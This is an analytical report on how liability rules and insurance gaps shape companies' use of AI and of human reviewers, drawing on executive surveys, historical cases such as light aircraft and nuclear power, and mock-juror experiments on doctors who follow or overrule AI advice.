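An airline that loses insurance for its chatbot's mistakes may automate anyway. Most evidence on how companies respond to such a loss comes from surveys of executives. Older technologies offer better evidence because liability or insurance for them sometimes changed abruptly, and researchers could see what happened next.

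### Three much-quoted figures

Trout and colleagues cite survey results showing that about 60 percent of business leaders have slowed AI projects, more than 90 percent want insurance for AI, and only one in five has mature governance of autonomous agents. They call it "no coincidence" that so many leaders both hesitate and want insurance.

The three figures come from separate surveys of different people. The first is in Apotheker (2026), *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, the second in Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, and the third in Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026).

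| Figure | Who answered | Who ran the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 60% slowed AI | 640 chief executives, mostly of companies with revenue above $500 million | BCG, a consultancy |
| Over 90% want AI insurance | 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions, in six countries | The Geneva Association, whose members are insurers' chief executives |
| 21% have mature governance of agents | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | Deloitte, a consultancy |

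According to Apotheker, a BCG partner, the chief executives had slowed AI "due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". Those concerns may or may not include liability. An executive might worry about lawsuits, annoyed customers, or an agent that deletes the company's own database. An executive who postponed one project by a month could also give the same answer as one who cancelled ten.

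The same survey suggests that the slowing was mild. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) reports that 94 percent of organisations would continue investing even if AI did not pay off in 2026, and that they expected to double their AI spending to about 1.7 percent of revenue. When respondents chose their top three worries, 53 percent included data privacy and cybersecurity, 41 percent a lack of control over or understanding of AI decisions, 39 percent regulation, and 38 percent technological failure. Liability to injured people was not among the worries BCG published. In Deloitte's survey, half the respondents worried about legal, intellectual property or regulatory compliance, but that answer does not separate customer lawsuits from regulators' fines.

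Chief executives also feel pressure to move faster. In one BCG survey, half of them thought their jobs depended on getting AI right. In a later BCG survey, *Split Decisions* (2026), 61 percent of the 351 chief executives who took part thought their boards were rushing AI, according to EME Outlook's *Boston Consulting Group Survey Finds CEOs and Boards Divided*.

The insurance survey, conducted in February 2025, excluded any company that had stayed away from AI because it could not get cover. Respondents had to work for an organisation that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within the previous three years. Jia and colleagues asked them "What Gen-AI-related risks do you want covered by your insurance?", which makes it easy to name at least one. More than half chose cybersecurity, and liability to customers and suppliers came second.

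More than two thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10 percent extra for AI cover. Jia and colleagues call this "surprisingly high" and advise interpreting it cautiously, since nobody had to pay. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance, while frequent minor failures made little difference. That fits the theory that companies buy insurance mainly against losses they could not absorb.

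When Jia and colleagues asked what made AI hard to adopt, 36.5 percent chose a shortage of skilled staff and 34.2 percent chose poor or inaccessible data. The options also included cost, ethics and resistance from colleagues or customers, but not liability or missing insurance. A respondent who had stopped a project for either reason could only have chosen "other". More than 60 percent of the medium-sized and large companies believed that their existing policies already covered generative AI. Some were probably right, given how much silent coverage there was, but even those who were wrong had no reason to slow down, since they thought they were insured.

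In Deloitte's survey, 21 percent of companies had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, but this doesn't show that the rest were holding back. Of the companies surveyed, 23 percent used AI agents at least moderately and 74 percent expected to within two years, so many without mature governance evidently planned to go ahead. Trout and colleagues contrast Deloitte's result with a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and infer that underwriters are too relaxed. They may be right, but a company could manage a simple chatbot adequately without having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

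### Doctors' worries about liability

Doctors have a more personal reason to worry, since a patient can sue them for following bad advice from an AI. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors at one health system in the American Midwest. The doctors discussed hypothetical tools, including a therapy chatbot and software that suggests diagnoses. They raised legal liability as a risk, along with misguided clinical judgment, extra work and harm to patients. The researchers did not rank these worries, and they held the interviews in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

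In a 2023 American Medical Association survey, more than four in five doctors said that not being liable for an AI model's errors would be important to their adopting AI, close to the share who said the same of data privacy. Doctors did not get that protection from liability, but the association's surveys found that the share using some form of AI rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. Many used it for notes, billing codes and other paperwork, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone. Liability may therefore have influenced which tasks doctors gave to AI more than whether they used it.

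### What companies did

Company spending on AI grew quickly while executives said they were cautious. Trout and colleagues say that spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, citing Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo's figures are $11.5 billion in 2024 and 3.2 times as much, $37 billion, in 2025, an increase of about 220 percent. The estimate combines a survey of roughly 500 American decision-makers with Menlo's own model of the market. It excludes chips, the cost of running models on cloud services, and AI features in existing software (Menlo Ventures 2025, notes).

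Little of this money went to systems that act alone. Menlo Ventures counted only 16 percent of companies' AI deployments as true agents, which plan, act and adapt to the results. Of the $8.4 billion spent on general-purpose applications, 86 percent went to assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise and 10 percent to agent platforms. Companies might have preferred assistants because a person remained responsible for the output, or because the agents of 2025 did not work well enough.

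McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) in May and June 2026, about five months after ISO's exclusions became available to insurers. The share of companies deploying agents beyond pilots had risen from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, but had stayed at 22 percent among smaller companies.

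A loss of insurance could produce this pattern, because large companies can negotiate their policy wording or insure themselves. But large companies can also afford more engineers, and about a fifth of all respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. Shavell's model does not clearly predict that companies with few assets will be more cautious, either.

Respondents most often reported using agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. A company worried about lawsuits might start in these areas because mistakes there tend to harm the company itself before they harm a customer, but these are also the areas where agents work best.

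Tinkoff and colleagues also give a reason to distrust predictions about automation. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year, about double the share who reported a reduction a year later.

Many companies still have people supervising AI. *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), a survey of just 100 senior technology leaders by the technology investor Battery Ventures, found that 70 percent kept a human "in or on the loop" and only 5 percent expected fully autonomous systems. "In or on the loop" covers both an employee who approves every refund and one who glances at a dashboard. The figure also does not show whether companies kept people involved because of insurers, lawyers or unreliable software.

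### How to measure the brake

None of these figures compares companies that lost AI cover with similar companies that kept it. Suppose 20 percent of companies in both groups let AI decide without approval. A year after insurers attach exclusions to one group's policies, the share is 30 percent in that group and 38 percent in the other. The estimated effect of the exclusions is

$$(30 - 20) - (38 - 20) = -8 \text{ percentage points}$$

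Automation has grown in both groups, so a survey of the first group alone would suggest that there was no brake. (The numbers are invented.)

The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the exclusions, which is unlikely because insurers choose which policies get them. If insurers attach exclusions mainly to the heaviest users of AI, the companies without cover may automate fastest, and exclusions will appear to encourage automation. A researcher could instead use the dates when different states approved the same insurer's form, since a company has little influence over when a state approves it.

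For lost cover to slow companies down, they must also know they have lost it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies AI risk evidence to underwriters, as saying that companies have lost protections they assumed they had, "often without notice".

AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, has published an estimate that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of economic output over a decade. Trout and colleagues explain that the company took the International Monetary Fund's forecast that AI would raise US output by 5.4 percent in ten years, then lowered the country's score for AI preparedness. The forecast gain is worth about $2 trillion, so the estimate in effect assumes that better insurance accounts for a tenth of it. The estimate is not based on observed delays at any company.

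### Light aircraft

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 light aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Over roughly the first half of that period, the industry's annual payments for liability claims rose from about $24 million to more than $200 million. Small planes can fly for decades, so a manufacturer might have to defend a design from the 1950s. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed liability.

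The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes and parts more than 18 years old, with exceptions that included claims by victims who were not aboard. Cessna had promised to resume production if Congress passed the law, and it opened a new factory in Kansas in 1996. In 2000 the industry shipped 2,816 planes, three times as many as in 1994 but only 16 percent of the 1978 total.

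Cessna's return is good evidence that liability affected its decision. Liability is harder to blame for the whole collapse, because annual shipments had fallen by 76 percent by 1982, before claims payments peaked. Fuel prices, high interest rates, a recession and a large stock of used planes also discouraged buyers. The recovery after 1994 coincided with an economic boom.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, compared planes before and after they passed the 18-year limit, when owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. Accidents became roughly 14 percent less likely after that point. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they had to bear more of the loss.

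A similar limit would do little for AI developers, who replace their models within months or a few years. Helland and Tabarrok's result is more relevant. If the law protected developers from liability, the companies that use AI might check its output more carefully, provided they could tell when it was wrong. A refund clerk with nine seconds per case lacks the kind of control that a pilot has when inspecting a plane or declining to fly in bad weather.

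### Medical implants

In the late 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, a material made by DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had earned a few cents from the Teflon in each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

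In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the scandals over those products could have directly reduced demand for them. Suppliers' own patents for new polymers did not fall significantly, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

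This case provides the most convincing measurement of the four, because the other devices show what might have happened without the lawsuits. But patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and some companies may have kept developing implants without patenting them. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which let most suppliers leave such lawsuits early unless their materials didn't meet the agreed specifications.

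Like DuPont, AI developers supply a general-purpose product to many industries, and could forbid its use in a small, risky one if lawsuits there cost more than the sales were worth. A hospital might then lose access to a model even if its doctors carefully checked the output. But developers already use contracts to pass much of the risk to customers, and healthcare is a much larger market for them than implants were for DuPont.

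Liability can also encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that patents for medical devices fell when US states limited doctors' malpractice liability. Doctors who face expensive lawsuits have more reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. By the same logic, liability for AI errors could increase demand for software that checks AI, and that software might replace human reviewers.

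### Terrorism cover after 11 September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, most commercial property policies covered terrorism without naming it, much as some policies now cover AI. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism, and most states let insurers exclude it.

In 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, an association of property companies, reported that developers had delayed or cancelled more than $15 billion of projects because they lacked terrorism insurance. The association was lobbying for federal help at the time. The economy had been in recession in 2001, and some investors may have avoided skyscrapers for fear of another attack, whether or not insurance was available.

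The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover again. In return, the government promised to pay 90 percent of an insurer's losses from a major attack above a deductible. Still, only about a quarter of the broker Marsh's clients bought the cover in 2003, though the share rose to nearly 60 percent by 2005. A lack of insurance had evidently not been holding back the companies that declined it. Insurance mattered more to developers whose lenders would not finance a building without it.

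The US government closed the country's airspace on the day of the attacks for security reasons, although Trout and colleagues attribute the grounding of commercial aviation to the collapse of this market. About a week later, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would sharply reduce cover for harm to people on the ground from war or terrorism. That could have stopped many airlines from flying, but governments began providing the missing cover within days. The episode shows how quickly a government will act when the loss of insurance threatens an industry it considers essential.

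### Nuclear power

In 1957 a US government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover. Manufacturers and electricity companies were unwilling to build commercial reactors on those terms, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It added $500 million of government cover and limited the combined liability of all parties to $560 million.

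No commercial nuclear industry existed before the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for accidents, so a before-and-after comparison is impossible. The government was also paying for research and subsidising early plants. The best evidence that the cap mattered comes from a lawsuit over two planned nuclear power stations in the Carolinas. A federal court found it substantially likely that Duke Power could not complete and run them without the Act. The Supreme Court accepted that finding in 1978 and upheld the cap.

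But the cap on liability did not keep the nuclear industry growing. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of that decade, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Many of the cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which was only one of the industry's problems. Trout and colleagues say the accident set nuclear power back by a decade, and they warn that a serious AI accident could do the same to AI adoption.

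Congress later replaced most of the government's cover with a shared fund. Each operator now buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident's damages exceed that, all operators must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the remaining subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Although this protection is worth little on average, a company may refuse to proceed without it, because a single uninsured accident could bankrupt the company.

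### Where AI differs

In the terrorism and nuclear cases, a lender or regulator could stop a project that lacked insurance. Lenders refused to finance buildings without terrorism cover, and a reactor operator needs proof of financial protection to get a licence. A company can usually let an AI agent issue refunds without asking a lender or regulator. If its insurer excludes AI, the company can keep using the agent and bear the risk itself. The lack of cover would slow adoption more if large customers demanded proof of AI insurance before signing a contract.

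The four historical studies also measured how many planes, patents or buildings an industry produced, not whether people kept control of decisions. A Cessna needed a pilot both before and after 1994. A company that uses AI, however, can respond to the same liability by using less AI or by adding a human reviewer, and a fall in spending would not show which it did.

Government relief could affect reviewers differently depending on its form. A cap on what a company owes for each error would reduce the value of preventing errors. If the lender in the earlier worked example owed at most $1,000 for a wrongful decision that cost the victim $2,500, the value of careful review to the lender would fall from $4.20 per decision to $1.68, below its $4 cost. A backstop for disasters would leave that calculation almost unchanged, because the lender would still pay for its ordinary mistakes, directly or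 through its premium. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and want governments to provide most of the cover above that.

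## Experiments on who is blamed for following or overruling AI

If a company keeps a human reviewer, her decision whether to disagree with the AI may depend on how she expects a jury to react if she turns out to be wrong. Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where a doctor can follow or overrule an AI's advice and an injured patient can sue over either choice.

Few of these cases reach a jury, but Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, point out that the likely verdict still influences settlements. Suppose a patient claims $1 million. The claim is worth about $500,000 before legal costs if both sides expect juries to favour patients in half of such cases, and about $750,000 if they expect three-quarters. A hospital therefore has a reason to tell its doctors which choice is legally safer before anyone sues.

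Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, have particular reason to think about juries. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases in which 71.3 percent of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6 percent in other specialties. Payments on radiology claims since 2010 averaged $344,197. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than half of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The doctors Stroud and colleagues interviewed also worried about their legal position when their assessment differed from an AI's.

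### Disagreeing on the record

A small experiment suggests that this worry can change what doctors do. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with what they believed were different AI programs. The researchers had invented the AI's results and made 12 of them wrong. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not be saved.

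The table shows how often the radiologists made mistakes on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| Session | Ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan | Missed a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results not saved | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results saved | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI results saved, with a box around suspicious areas | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The radiologists agreed with false alarms more often when the AI's results were saved. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing seems legally safer when the AI's answer is on file. But the evidence is thin. They excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the study's purpose, and the other five each saw only eight false alarms, so the difference is about two decisions out of 40. The increase in missed cancers could be due to chance. Most of the deference also appeared when the AI's results would not be saved, which suggests automation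 bias (trusting automated advice too readily) more than fear of lawsuits. But the radiologists knew that no patient could sue them, and the possibility of a real lawsuit might have a stronger effect.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Some legal scholars expected courts to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because malpractice law traditionally protects doctors who provide standard care. Tobia and his co-authors tested this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults.

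Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

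| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI's advice raised the doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice was therefore rated more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against it. Tobia and colleagues describe this difference as small, and conclude that malpractice law might even encourage doctors to follow AI.

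The researchers excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks and 11 others, leaving 1,356. The results held when they included everyone. It is less clear how well the ratings predict verdicts, because participants judged the doctor without discussing the case with other jurors or hearing experts argue for each side. A judge can also end a case before trial if nobody disputes that the doctor provided standard care, so a doctor who rejected unusual advice might never face a jury that would disapprove.

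### Doctors judging other doctors

In Germany, judges decide malpractice cases and rely heavily on independent medical experts appointed by the court. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the chemotherapy experiment with American adults, German adults and German hospital doctors. They asked the doctors to imagine being the medical expert in the case and everyone else to imagine being a juror. Everyone had to assume that the treatment had caused the harm and judge only whether the decision was reasonable.

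The researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2024. After excluding people who failed attention checks or did not finish, they analysed answers from 1,202 of 2,291 American adults, 1,358 of 2,283 German adults and 248 of 387 German doctors.

| Doctor's decision | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, following the AI | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
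| Unusual dose, following the AI | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Participants in all three groups rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose as significantly more reasonable than one who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues say the American results replicate the 2020 study, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But following the AI now raised the American ratings by only 0.42 points for either dose, about a third of the earlier effect. This suggests that the legal benefit of following AI advice may be much smaller than the original experiment implied. It doesn't prove that Americans had become less impressed by medical AI, because the two studies recruited people differently and worded the question slightly differently.

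The German doctors were the most lenient group. When the doctor they were judging had followed the AI, they rated the unusual dose as highly as the standard one. Tacconelli and his co-authors conclude that all three groups considered both the AI's advice and standard care, but this result means the German doctors' answers support that conclusion less clearly than those of the other two groups.

The paper also concludes that accepting and rejecting unusual advice were equally reasonable in every group. The test treats any difference below half a standard deviation as negligible, which for the German doctors was about 0.7 points. Their answers are compatible with a penalty of up to 0.67 points for rejecting unusual advice, close to the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice that the paper treats as important. A larger sample might therefore have shown that German doctors disapprove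 of overruling the AI in both situations.

These doctors came from four university hospitals and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than the experts whom German courts appoint. They also judged only this one case. Still, the results are no evidence that replacing jurors with doctors would protect someone who overruled an AI.

### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

A rating of 4.7 rather than 5.4 may not change a verdict, but in experiments about radiologists, researchers asked participants directly whether they would side with the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist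 had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. This fell to 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75 percent sided with the patient, although the radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same.

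Jurors have some reason to treat these cases differently, because a radiologist who misses a bleed may be more careless if an AI warning gave her a reason to look again. But jurors hear about only one warning and know it was correct, while the radiologist may see many false ones. If an AI flags 50 of every 1,000 scans and only 10 of those contain a bleed, a radiologist who dismisses 40 of the 50 warnings may be doing her job well.

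Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume that AI "gets everything perfect". Telling participants about its errors helped the radiologists. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the participants who knew nothing about its error rate sided with the patient. Among those told what share of the scans it cleared were actually abnormal, a third did. Bernstein says that people who know AI is imperfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. Disclosure will weaken radiologists' incentive to agree with the AI only if it helps those who contradict the AI more than those who make the same mistake as it.

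### A reason to agree

If juries behave like these participants, a hospital can benefit from keeping a doctor involved, while the doctor benefits from agreeing with the AI. The conflict with good care can be seen in a simple calculation:

$$\text{chance of losing a lawsuit} = \text{chance of harm} \times \text{chance of losing if harm occurs}$$

Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of harm if her doctor follows the AI and an 8 percent chance if the doctor overrules it. If every injured patient sues, and juries side with 50 percent of patients whose doctors followed the AI and 75 percent of those whose doctors overruled it, then overruling the AI is better for the patient but raises the doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit from 5 to 6 percent. Overruling is legally safer only if it cuts the chance of harm below 6.7 percent. Even a self-interested doctor should therefore overrule the AI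 when confident that it is badly wrong, but might follow it when only fairly sure that it is.

In radiology, this pressure pushes mostly toward extra testing. A radiologist who orders another test after the AI clears a scan is unlikely to be sued for being too careful, but one who dismisses an AI alarm risks having ignored a correct warning. She may therefore still catch some of the cancers the AI misses but fail to overrule its false alarms. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face the discomfort and anxiety of extra tests, and everyone shares the cost.

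### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The same research group found a way to reduce the penalty radiologists face for disagreeing with AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment with 282 people, using the brain-bleed case in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the warning, and found no bleed either time.

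Of the 142 participants who read about a single reading, 106 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 percent) who read about two readings. The sample is modest, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points. The result for two readings was close to the 56 percent in the earlier study's version without AI and the 50 percent in its version where the AI made the same mistake. A radiologist who forms her own opinion first may therefore have little legal reason to abandon it.

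AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but this is a strange explanation for the verdicts because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. Participants may simply have given her credit for examining the scan independently. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that the law should similarly consider whether a doctor's decision-making as a whole fell below a reasonable standard.

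The second reading protected the radiologist but did not help the patient. A careful first reading might catch errors in practice, and the researchers expect it to reduce automation bias, but this experiment did not measure accuracy. A hospital might get some of the same protection by having radiologists glance at each scan before opening the AI's result. The experiment also leaves out the case in which a radiologist spots a bleed but changes her mind after seeing that the AI cleared the scan, which would make her first opinion evidence against her.

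Whether a hospital would pay for two readings depends on how often these lawsuits arise. If a lost claim costs $344,000, cutting the chance of losing by 22 percentage points saves about $75,000 per claim. At $10 for each extra reading, the hospital would break even if one scan in 7,500 led to a lawsuit over a warning that a radiologist had wrongly dismissed. The hospital could not save money by reading only the flagged scans twice, because the radiologist must give her first opinion before she knows which ones the AI flagged.

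### Blame outside medicine

Fewer experiments exist outside medicine, and most concern people who use or supervise an automated system, not employees who approve its decisions. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time, meets an unfamiliar situation and suddenly hands control to the driver, who fails to prevent a crash. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

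Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but still gave them about 10 points more responsibility than attentive drivers on a 100-point scale. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as those who had chosen to read. They held the manufacturer much less responsible than the driver, and no more responsible when the driver was less able to take over. The Benavides jury also put most of the fault on the driver, but it heard detailed evidence about Tesla's design, which a short written scenario cannot supply.

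Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign blame they would otherwise place on an AI. They asked 199 Americans to divide fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI. The cases included a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted business data. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36 percent assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

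One participant's answers about the manuscript changed like this:

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can be at fault | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| AI cannot be at fault | 25% | 45% | 30% | Not allowed |

If the company had absorbed the AI's share, it would have been 55 percent at fault. If the leak cost the victim $100,000 and each party paid only for its own share, the company would owe $30,000 instead of $55,000.

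In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of its share of the blame to the user or victim, but this includes people who increased everyone else's share in proportion. In 27 percent, the user or victim gained more than a proportional share. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people blamed both developers and users for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

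An employee who approves an AI agent's action might be blamed in the same way as these users, but this is a guess. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviews the agent's decisions. The book discusses a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, and argues that her approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. If juries agreed, nominal review would give organisations much less protection from liability.

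The threat of blame can make a reviewer more careful only if she feels responsible for the result. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI either left all six possible responses available or narrowed them to four, two or one, and participants could also reject every option. Those with only one option felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, but were no better at preventing crashes. An employer could therefore make a reviewer feel accountable by giving her a second option, without improving her review. The participants were not trained supervisors, and no real drone was at risk.

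### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray used to look for breast cancer. A trial tested whether AI could reduce this work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to ordinary screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram's risk, sent it to one or two radiologists based on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them.

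Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of ruling out an increase of 20 percent or more. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent, and many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

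A person still read every mammogram. About 90 percent went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so 1,000 women needed roughly 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, which counted as no worse under the trial's rules. One radiologist working with AI found 4 percent more than two radiologists.

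A hospital that has two radiologists read every mammogram for fear of lawsuits may be paying for work that adds little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists with AI found 269 on the same women's mammograms. The second radiologist added only about 3 percent, though a hospital might still think eight more cancers worth the extra readings. Swedish hospitals have less to fear from juries, since patients there can claim compensation from an insurance scheme without proving negligence.

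An American hospital that copied the Swedish method would have most mammograms read once, by a radiologist who could see the AI's marks. That is close to the arrangement mock jurors judged most harshly in the brain-bleed case. If the hospital protected itself by having a radiologist read every mammogram without AI first, 1,000 women would need about 2,100 readings, slightly more than Sweden needed before it introduced AI. The readings with AI might be quicker, but the hospital would still lose much of the saving, and the Swedish trial did not test whether the extra readings would find more cancers.

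## Observations of human review in working systems

Mock jurors know only what researchers tell them about a reviewer, but in working systems, time logs and approval rates can show whether reviewers check anything. Companies rarely publish these figures, so much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and lawsuits in which the parties still dispute the facts.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

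Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, even if its designers and managers had more control over what went wrong.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down after operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers still blamed human error.

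In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people aboard died. Two of the three pilots had mostly flown aircraft in which the crew monitors more than it flies. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, so only the pilots could be at fault.

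Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. People seem more likely to blame an operator who looks as if she could have stopped the accident, especially in the first days of news coverage.

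Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. The two can fall on different parties. In Tempe, for example, prosecutors charged Uber's test driver, but Uber paid the settlement. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to English medical law. Suppose software recommends insulin for a diabetic patient. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, but she must either accept its advice or make her own decision instead, and she may be legally responsible either way.

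An injured patient has good reasons to sue the doctor rather than the developer. To win against the developer, the patient must find and prove a defect in software that even experts may struggle to interpret, and British product liability law may not cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer, which is vicariously liable, can usually pay.

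The doctor therefore bears the finding of fault, the hospital usually bears the cost, and the developer may pay nothing. Her involvement protects the developer from liability much more than it protects the hospital that employs her. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, wants the law reformed. Mondaq reports the group's concern that doctors could face claims for rejecting good AI advice as well as for following bad advice. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting the advice is the riskier choice.

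### Cigna's batch denials

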